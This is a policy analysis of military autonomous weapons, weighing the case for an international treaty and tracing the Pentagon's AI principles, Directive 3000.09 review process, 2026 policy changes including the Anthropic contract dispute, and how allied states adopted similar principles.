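In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre considered talk of an AI arms race overblown because military spending on AI was still modest. They were more worried about a "race to the bottom" on safety. Armies want weapons that work and have testing offices to make sure of it, but this is a more convincing safeguard in peacetime than in war. During the Second World War, Germany took money from proven weapons for jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Competitive pressure is also strong today. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon believes it must have the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead.

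*Premise 2. Skipping tests is more dangerous with machine learning than with older software.*

When an older automated air defence system failed, engineers could trace why. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that developers train a modern model on examples instead of programming each step, and that its behaviour is hard to predict in conditions unlike its training. Drone makers can learn more from combat than from any test range, but only when someone sees whether the drone hit or missed. If a drone without a video link kills the wrong person, its developers may never find out.

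*Premise 3. An international agreement could ease the pressure.*

Many American defence officials see the opposite risk. Former Pentagon policy chief Michèle Flournoy (2023) argued that the United States must adopt responsible AI faster or it could lose its military superiority. A country that slows down alone gives its rival an advantage, and if it shares its testing methods, the rival may build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre concede that sharing these methods may help a rival, but they argue that governments have to weigh the danger of an adversary's reliable weapons against the danger of its unreliable ones. Near a disputed border, the unreliable ones may be worse. A government can also describe how it organises its tests without revealing what a weapon can do.

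### Cheap weapons for armed groups

*Premise 1. Armed groups will be able to get autonomous weapons.*

Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, write that insurgents as well as governments use unmanned vehicles and algorithms in Myanmar and Sudan. The insurgents' drones do not necessarily choose their own targets, and piloted drones may already do what most groups need. Autonomy would still help these groups, because they would need fewer trained pilots and their opponents could not stop an attack by jamming the radio link. Getting a suitable computer is unlikely to be difficult, since Russia's Molniya drones carry a commercial one.

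*Premise 2. These weapons would let small groups do much more harm.*

In *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, a 2021 discussion, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used autonomous drones as her obvious example of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The fear is that a few people might launch hundreds of drones, because the drones need no pilots. A single small drone is not a weapon of mass destruction, since it carries far less explosive than a truck bomb. The attack remains a forecast, because the attackers would still have to buy, arm and transport all the drones.

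*Premise 3. A treaty between governments would slow the spread.*

The weakest premise of the argument is that a treaty would keep AI weapons from armed groups. These groups do not sign treaties, and they can buy drone parts such as cameras, motors and small computers in ordinary shops. Supporters can point to the Australia Group's success with chemical weapons technology, but drone parts have many more legitimate buyers than chemical precursors do. A treaty could do more about finished military weapons, which groups might steal or receive from a friendly government.

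### Gaps in responsibility

*Premise 1. When software picks the target, no person has chosen the victim.*

The ICRC itself rejects part of this claim. In its view, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and remains accountable for it. A court can judge a commander's decision to send a drone into a crowded town to search for targets. But it can judge only the launch, and a commander who acted in good faith is hard to convict.

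*Premise 2. This leaves more deaths without anyone to blame than other weapons do.*

Critics reply that every weapon has accidents. When a guided bomb's fin jams and the bomb hits a house, usually nobody goes to prison. But engineers can measure how often fins jam and tell the commander. A recognition program may fail in a new way in each new town, so the share of deaths that nobody foresaw could be larger. Nobody knows how much larger, and it depends on how narrowly the commander limits the weapon's search.

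*Premise 3. New rules could narrow the gap.*

Even under a treaty, prosecutors would depend on evidence held by the army they are investigating. But the treaty could require armies to create that evidence, for example by naming an officer for each launch and recording what the software detected. Computers can keep better records than frightened soldiers. However, governments could already order this without a treaty, and an army that wanted to hide a crime could still delete the records.

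### The moral objection

*Premise 1. Only a person should decide to kill a person.*

The ICRC has objected that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". Unlike a person, a program that only compares measurements with a target profile cannot understand what a death means or hesitate.

The hardest objection to requiring a human decision is that the victim dies either way. Artillery crews fire at coordinates and rarely see whom they kill. If a program killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, more civilians would die under the requirement. Its defenders can reply that an artillery officer may still learn that the enemy is surrendering and stop firing. But that reply is about results, and a better program could also stop firing when the enemy surrenders. Evidence cannot settle whether the manner of killing matters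 in itself, and anyone who thinks it does has to accept that more people may sometimes die because of that principle.

*Premise 2. An autonomous weapon takes this decision away from people.*

The ICRC's legal analysis creates a difficulty for its moral objection to letting software decide whom to kill. If a human always decides to attack, as the ICRC insists, the software does not really decide anything. The ICRC's best answer is that the human chooses a type of target, an area and a period, but never judges the particular person who dies. This does not matter when the target is an incoming missile, but a fighter may be wounded or surrender a second before the strike, and the law then protects him.

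### The case for leaving the law alone

At a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference in September 2026, the Russian delegate said that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. He also said that human control was important, but that each state should decide what form it takes.

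There is a good argument against new rules. International humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target, and it governs every attack with the weapons it allows. A new rule would therefore either repeat the law or forbid an attack that would have been lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross partly agrees, since it thinks a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants.

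Governments read the same law differently. If an army launches a swarm that makes twenty strikes in two hours, lawyers disagree about whether this is one attack or twenty, and whether an attack begins at launch or when a drone finds its target. The answer affects when the commander must check for civilians and how he weighs the expected deaths against the military gain. The ICRC would treat each strike as a separate attack that begins at launch. At the September meeting, the United States said that the government experts had needed more time to agree on how existing rules apply and when a modified system requires a new review. This would not have been so difficult if the law were already clear enough. But governments could clarify the law through shared guidance, so the disagreement alone does not prove they need a treaty.

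Russia also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. It gave no figures, but the idea is plausible. Soldiers sometimes shoot because they are frightened, tired or angry, while a drone doesn't need to protect itself and can wait until its target is clear. If such weapons did spare civilians, a ban would lead to more deaths, and the existing duty to take precautions could favour their use. Evidence that they do would have to come from the conditions in which an army wants to use them. Horowitz and Scharre note that self-driving cars may be safer than human drivers in some settings but kill someone in others where a human would have had no trouble. The possibility of saving lives is a strong reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but hardly a reason to oppose testing them or limiting where armies use them.

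A third objection is that definitions will become outdated. The 1899 ban on gas shells did not cover the canisters used at Ypres, and in September 2026 India warned against stigmatising technologies that are still changing quickly. The ICRC, like the Pentagon, tries to avoid this problem by defining autonomous weapons by function, whether or not they use AI. This definition covers old contact mines and would cover swarms not yet invented. It also covers the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, which few governments would give up, so a treaty based on it would need exceptions that could themselves become outdated. India's worry about stigma has less historical support. Bans on antipersonnel mines and blinding lasers did not stop armies from developing anti-vehicle mines or lasers that destroy equipment.

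Finally, rivals may cheat. Horowitz and Scharre think this would hurt democracies most, because they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. An article in Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, but easier still when there are no rules. Cheating is a more serious objection to a rule about hidden software than to one about visible conduct, such as keeping autonomous drones out of a disputed strait.

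### Bans, limits and better communication

The five arguments support different measures, and only the moral objection leads directly to a ban.

| Argument | What it supports | Why it does not justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental escalation | Better communication, including agreed conduct near rival forces | The danger comes from encounters between rivals, not from every use of the weapons |
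| Cutting tests | Better communication about how each side tests | Rivals rush partly because they suspect each other of rushing |
| Spread to armed groups | Limits on exports and transfers | The groups would ignore a ban on use |
| Gaps in responsibility | Limits on use, with records of each launch | A commander can answer for a small area and a short time |
| Moral objection | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | It has no force when the target is a missile or an empty radar station |

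Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, proposed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the rules that the United States and the Soviet Union set in the 1970s for unplanned encounters at sea. It would give governments basic guidelines and a procedure to follow after an accident. She thinks such accidents are only a matter of time. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) had already recommended Cold War confidence-building measures as a model for managing the risks of military AI.

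The existing rules do have a gap. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) notes that the Russian pilots' behaviour over the Black Sea would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. An agreement to treat uncrewed aircraft like crewed ones would not require anyone to give up a weapon, and two governments could adopt it without waiting for others.

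The record of similar agreements is mixed. Horowitz and Scharre report that incidents between American and Chinese forces continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. India and China also had agreements about their border and still clashed there in 2020. But both sides generally avoided firearms, as they had promised, which probably kept the death toll down.

Kahn's agreement would do almost nothing for civilians in a war that has already begun. A procedure for accidents between Russia and Ukraine would not have saved the people killed in Zaporizhzhia. The ICRC's proposal comes closer to addressing such deaths. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, because using them amounts to firing blind. It would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and number of strikes, keep them away from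 civilians, and require that a human can supervise them and switch them off. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated the call for both bans in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC did so again after the November conference, A News reported.

The ban on unpredictable weapons rests on existing law more than on any of the five arguments. A weapon that nobody can aim is already illegal, so governments should find this ban easy to accept in principle. Deciding how much unpredictability is too much is harder, because no trained model is fully predictable. The ban on targeting people would change military practice more, and its legal case is strong where fighters can surrender or mix with civilians. The case is weaker on an isolated front line where everyone in view is an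 armed soldier, although soldiers can be wounded there too. There the ICRC has to rely more on the moral objection.

It is unclear whether the major military powers would accept either ban. At the September meeting, Singapore said that a binding treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would hardly be effective. Horowitz, quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, fears that multilateral talks could lose touch with what is actually happening. In *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre doubts that a complete ban is realistic but thinks governments could still agree on many practical regulations.

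Governments could adopt Kahn's accident rules while they continue to argue about the ICRC's bans. The two proposals aim to prevent different deaths, so progress on one is no reason to drop the other. However, Horowitz and Scharre warn that a broad code of conduct without specific commitments could reduce momentum for further cooperation. An accident agreement would be less open to this criticism if it specified exactly what a drone must do when it meets a foreign warship.

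## The Pentagon's AI principles and its approval process for autonomous weapons

The United States limits its own autonomous weapons mainly through Pentagon policy. In 2020 the defence secretary adopted five principles that apply to every military use of AI. Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, sets the steps that a weapon with autonomous functions must go through from design to use in battle. The directive's latest confirmed version is from January 2023. Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued it.

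### The five principles, applied to one drone

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that Eric Schmidt then chaired, proposed the principles in 2019. The defence secretary adopted them in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the official text of the directive, includes them and applies them to all AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. As an example, suppose the Pentagon wants to buy the truck-hunting drone in its most independent form, in which an officer sets an area, a time limit and the class "military truck", and software does everything else.

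The *responsible* principle requires personnel to use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for what the AI does. The officer who draws the search box therefore has to find out who else uses the road, and the army cannot blame the software if the drone hits a milk lorry. The principle does not specify whether the officer, the programmer or a general should answer for it.

The *equitable* principle calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. For example, a targeting program trained mostly on pictures of army trucks in European forests might work well there but mistake farm trucks for army trucks in the Middle East. Developers would have to measure its errors separately for each region and type of vehicle. The principle doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

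The drone is *traceable* only if the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and auditors can examine its data sources, design and methods. After a bad strike, investigators should be able to find out which software version the drone carried and which images its developers had used. They still may not learn why the program mistook a bus for a truck, because a trained model has no line of code that defines a truck.

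*Reliable* AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses for as long as it stays in service. This is probably the easiest principle to check. If a drone has passed tests only on desert roads in daylight, a commander who sends it to a town at dusk is ignoring the principle, even if the drone hits the right target.

The last principle, *governable*, requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that misbehaves. An operator with a radio link to the weapon could switch it off with an abort button. In case jamming cuts the link, designers can add a time limit, a geographic boundary and a rule to break off the attack when the situation is unclear, but these safeguards only help against problems that somebody foresaw.

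None of the five principles contains a number or rules out a particular weapon, which may be one reason other states have found similar lists easy to adopt. The directive assigns the Pentagon's research chief and its chief digital and AI officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Without such requirements, a manufacturer and a critic could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a drone complies.

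### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. It accepts some risk. Its glossary, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, defines minimising failure as reducing such attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

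The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system has barely changed since 2012. The first version described a system that acts without further intervention by a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 version drops the word "human", but the meaning is the same because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

The glossary does not define how narrow a "specific target group" must be for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, but it excludes general classes and types of target, such as a particular model of tank. A drone programmed to find "military trucks" is therefore autonomous, even if the search area is small. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens and the drones could continue after losing the signal, according to Just Security.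 Those drones appear to be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

Some homing missiles lock onto a target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile could therefore be classified differently in two armies if one of them fires it less carefully.

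The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The exclusion of cyber weapons is the most surprising, given how fast hostile programs can react to each other. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, but CSIS wants it to cover targeting software.

### From design to deployment

Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on its intended use.

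| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the truck an operator has marked | No |
| Automatic gun that protects a base or crewed ship from missiles while an operator supervises | No |
| The same gun protecting an uncrewed vessel on deployment | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |
| Drone that searches for enemy trucks by itself | Yes |
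| Drone that has both a marking mode and a searching mode | Yes |
| Automatic gun at a base that selects people as targets | Yes |

The exemptions for defence cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. People could still die, because an attacking aircraft may have a pilot. A regional commander who later wants to use an exempt weapon in some other way must first get the senior approval that the exemption waived.

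The armed service that wants the weapon decides which category it belongs in and must document its decision. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise, but only when a service asks. If a service wrongly classifies a drone as semi-autonomous, the senior reviewers may never see it.

The truck-hunting drone clearly needs the review. Before formal development, three people must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and resists tampering and hacking. They also want a test plan, a preliminary legal review and a plan for following the five principles. The drone must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator before continuing, and without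 a radio link it has to stop.

For smaller programmes, this first review can come after engineers have built and flown prototypes, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but putting a prototype into operational use does.

Testing has to be realistic and include opponents who adapt. For the drone, a test team might put camouflage on a bus, set out inflatable trucks, jam the satellite signal and change its own behaviour after the first attack. Testers also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, which matters most when drones work in groups. The directive has some testing protocols for AI, though they are general. Weapons with AI must be tested for the AI's robustness, and developers must show that they can quickly reprogram it with new data. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*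 incorrectly reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief, and the three reviewers look at results instead of plans. They verify that trained operators understand the controls, that a full legal review is complete and that someone is monitoring for changes in how or where the military uses the drone. If the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, it needs both approvals again. The directive does not define "substantially", but better recognition of the same trucks might not count, while adding pickups with machine guns to the target list probably would.

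The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. The separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, as does the law of war. In a war, though, the senior review may be the only point at which someone outside the service that wants the weapon can reject it.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are or what share of weapons they reject. When reporters asked about specific weapons in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any of them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

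The 2023 revision added little that would stop a weapon from being approved. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision at the Pentagon, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, Garamone (2023) also described the directive's core as unchanged. The revision added the five principles, a flowchart and the working group, and the text grew from 15 pages to 24. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions would help developers by making it easier to see what officials expected of them.

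### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. An officer who studies the road, sets the box and the time limit, and launches the drone may meet the standard even though nobody sees the truck before it explodes.

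The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is sensible up to a point, since a sailor can't approve each shot at missiles that will arrive in seconds, while an officer hunting trucks near a village usually has time to look. But a standard flexible enough to fit every case is difficult to violate. In practice, most of what it requires comes from reviewers, who check, for example, that a weapon's use is limited in time and area and that operators understand its controls.

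The directive defines weapons that attack without further human intervention and explains how to get them approved. A Defense Department official was therefore wrong to tell NOTUS in June 2026 that the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The statement could still be true of what American forces currently do. Another official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", according to an article that NDTV republished. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But an automatic gun defending a ship has an operator only on the loop. If switching on the gun counts as the critical decision, then someone who launches a Harpy is also in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes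 one kind of weapon from another.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January he instructed the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. This condition is broad, because no American law or policy forbids autonomous weapons.

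Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, and it rejected contract changes that would have removed those safeguards. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.

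Both sides have a serious argument. A military that relies on a model cannot let the supplier decide in the middle of a war which lawful operations to support, and voters did not elect Anthropic. But the supplier may know better than the buyer where its model fails, and the five principles also require the Pentagon to use AI only where tests show it works. Amodei's objection about reliability is therefore close to Pentagon policy, though the company's insistence on a human decision goes further.

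The current state of the dispute is uncertain. PureSource News, an anonymous news site, writes that the administration cancelled all of Anthropic's federal contracts and called it a supply-chain risk, that the company filed two lawsuits, and that the National Security Agency received a waiver to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. These claims need caution without court records or an official notice to support them. In June, Bloomberg was still describing Anthropic as a supplier of AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, which suggests the break may not be complete.

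### The April targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change. The document is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 version. Bloomberg saw the new version and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV carried.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person starts each action. It predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", known as human on the loop, and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

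The chapter shows that human approval of each strike is a current practice that planners expect to change. The official who spoke to Bloomberg could still say that a human is always in the loop because he was talking about the present. The chapter does not authorise any weapon, and military planners have to consider weapons that the military may never buy. A truck-hunting drone would still need its two approvals.

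On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and promised to keep human judgment at the centre. Some targeting experts hope that more AI would prevent mistakes, for instance by comparing a target file with Google Maps and flagging discrepancies for a person to check. That check would need far less autonomy than the doctrine describes.

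### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. Its policy section calls for agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to test AI systems rigorously. The memorandum does not require a human in the loop or order the Pentagon to drop the senior review. The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop could do.

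The memorandum also addresses the problem behind the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum calls for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the new rules. The memorandum replaced one on AI that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

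A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with six questions about the rewrite. Besides civilian deaths, Gallego (2026) worries that hastily tested weapons might fire on American or allied troops, and that an adversary might trick one into doing so. If the host country then closed its bases or airspace to American forces, the adversary would gain more than it could by shooting down the drone. He gives no example of such an attempt, but spoofing and decoys are ordinary military tactics, and the directive lists both as possible causes of failure. He also asked whether the Pentagon tells allies when it fields autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June, and had heard nothing when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

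Others were calmer. Horowitz told NOTUS he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and had designed the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said any AI policy might be out of date in six months, which is an argument for the yearly review.

It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon issued the revision, and public documents don't show whether the rewrite kept the senior review, tightened the definition of a target group or added targeting software. Congress should know, because by law the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain its reasons.

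### A command built for speed

Whatever the revision contains, it may soon come under strain from the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can learn and adapt together. Drones have caused an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so an army that takes years to buy a drone would struggle in a similar war.

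The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Hegseth set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it, under Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. They plan to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command.

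The president can create the command without a new law but must notify Congress within 60 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, and the command may need a new law for the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser wrote that the secretary could delegate the powers he already has if Congress did not act.

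These plans do not repeal the approval process, but it could be too slow for them. A front-line unit might want to change its drones' software every week, while the 2023 directive requires new tests after a change and two new approvals after a substantial one. The three senior officials could hardly examine fifty versions a year. They could approve a range of changes in advance, which would keep the process useful if the range were narrow enough to test. Otherwise the Pentagon would need waivers or a weaker rule.

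### Which safeguards rest on law

Congress has made the Pentagon report on autonomous weapons, but it has left most of the rules themselves to the Pentagon.

| Safeguard | Basis | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack | International law | No American official alone |
| Notice to Congress of changes to the directive | Defence act for fiscal 2024 | Congress |
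| Yearly report to Congress on approved and deployed autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029 | Defence act for fiscal 2025 | Congress |
| Notice to Congress of waivers | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Congress |
| The five principles | Secretary's memorandum and the directive | Defence secretary |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive | Defence secretary |
| Senior review before development and fielding | Directive | Defence secretary; the deputy can waive it |
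| Special testing rules for autonomous weapons | Directive | Defence secretary |
| A human in the loop for each strike | Current practice, according to officials | The Pentagon, without changing the directive |
| A supplier's limits on use | Contract | The Pentagon, by insisting on other terms or another supplier |

The duty to report waivers comes from AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which also adds legal reviews to the subjects of the yearly report. Under these laws, a secretary who scrapped the senior review would have to explain the change to the committees within a month, but stopping it would take a new law, which the president could veto.

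A separate law requires operational tests for the largest weapons programmes, but many cheap drones fall below its threshold. The legal review of new weapons is also less secure than it looks, because the United States is not a party to the protocol that contains Article 36 and the review depends in practice on Pentagon directives.

The Pentagon can change much of its review process by itself, as a memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows. Under the memorandum, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and generally finish legal reviews within 10 days of getting the necessary information, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official release reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These steps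 are reasonable for guns and jammers that protect bases, many of which would be exempt from the senior review anyway, but a 10-day legal review would be much harder to defend for a drone that hunts trucks.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the Pentagon's existing review process and its standard of appropriate human judgment into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer withdraw them. Liang reports that autonomous weapons would also have to allow for supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

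The committee took most of these provisions from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted them. Elsewhere the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. NOTUS points out that the text does not explain what human judgment would look like. The text does require more supervision than the directive, which could be a problem for the truck-hunting drone. If the drone has no radio link, an operator can neither supervise it nor intervene, and lawyers would have to decide whether a timer that ends the search is enough.

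The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the wording to the department. Over the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress. The Senate committee would give much of the work of checking the tests to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

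## How military AI principles spread to other states

The Pentagon can change its AI principles without outside approval, but other governments have already borrowed them. NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and 30 European countries, adopted a similar list 20 months after the US defence secretary did. Dozens of states have also endorsed a similar American declaration, which did not require them to ratify a treaty.

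In diplomacy, a norm is a shared expectation about how governments should behave. A national policy can become a norm when allies copy it into their own rules, or when the state that made it turns it into a declaration that other states can sign. It can also spread without a signed declaration, because an army that borrows another country's targeting software tends to get that country's standards with it.

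### Allies copy the list

NATO's defence ministers agreed on six principles for military AI in October 2021. Five closely match the Pentagon's, and the other is lawfulness. Both lists contain the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO kept all six when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, with more emphasis on testing. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States agreed to this list too. If a US defence secretary dropped the Pentagon's five principles, the country would still have agreed to NATO's six, although they aren't legally binding.

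Britain changed the American principles more, setting out five of its own in a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper. One is "human-centricity", the duty to assess how a system affects people, including civilians and the ministry's own staff, which has no equivalent in the Pentagon's list. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, quotes the British commitment to "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". That sounds stricter than the American wording, because campaigners for a treaty also demand "meaningful human control". But Britain accepts that limits set before launch can count as involvement, so an officer who sends a drone to hunt trucks within a set area might satisfy both the British and American standards.

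The phrase "context-appropriate" has since appeared in the working text of the Geneva experts. British influence may explain this, or the phrase may suit governments that cannot agree on anything firmer.

### The American declaration

The US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. IET, the British engineering institution, reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, invited all states "to join us in implementing international norms". The revised version of November 2023 contains ten measures. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that 45 states had joined, and Vergun soon reported 47 in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Libya, but not China.

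| Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Declaration, 2023 | Lost or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Staff take appropriate care; senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Added senior oversight; accountability moved to the introduction |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation | Proactive steps against unintended bias | Almost unchanged |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | A state's own defence staff can audit methods, data and design; users get training | Added training against automation bias |
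| Reliable | Reliability | Defined uses, with testing throughout a system's life | NATO added certification; the declaration added checks on systems that keep learning |
| Governable | Governability | Safeguards against failures | Weakened: switching a system off became an example instead of a requirement |
| No equivalent | Lawfulness | Legal reviews and other steps to comply with international law | Added |

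The declaration is more useful than the Pentagon's list for software that keeps learning after delivery, because states are supposed to check that updates haven't damaged its safety features. The measure on senior officials resembles the review in the Pentagon's directive, but it doesn't name the reviewers or require two separate approvals. The ten measures don't include the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." Washington also dropped a measure from the February version that would have kept humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

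CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) described the result as a blueprint for a growing consensus, rather than a binding treaty or a detailed framework. The consensus was in fact growing at that time.

### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, where companies and academics meet alongside governments. Each summit produced a voluntary text.

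| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Most of the summit figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a Singapore institute. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, implies that China also opted out at the summit in The Hague, but the RSIS paper lists China among the supporters there.

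In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration on the day. By July 2026 the Spanish government's official list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 signatories, including 24 of NATO's 32 members but not the United States or China. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, had not signed. Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and had signed, so sharing a border with Russia does not explain much by itself.

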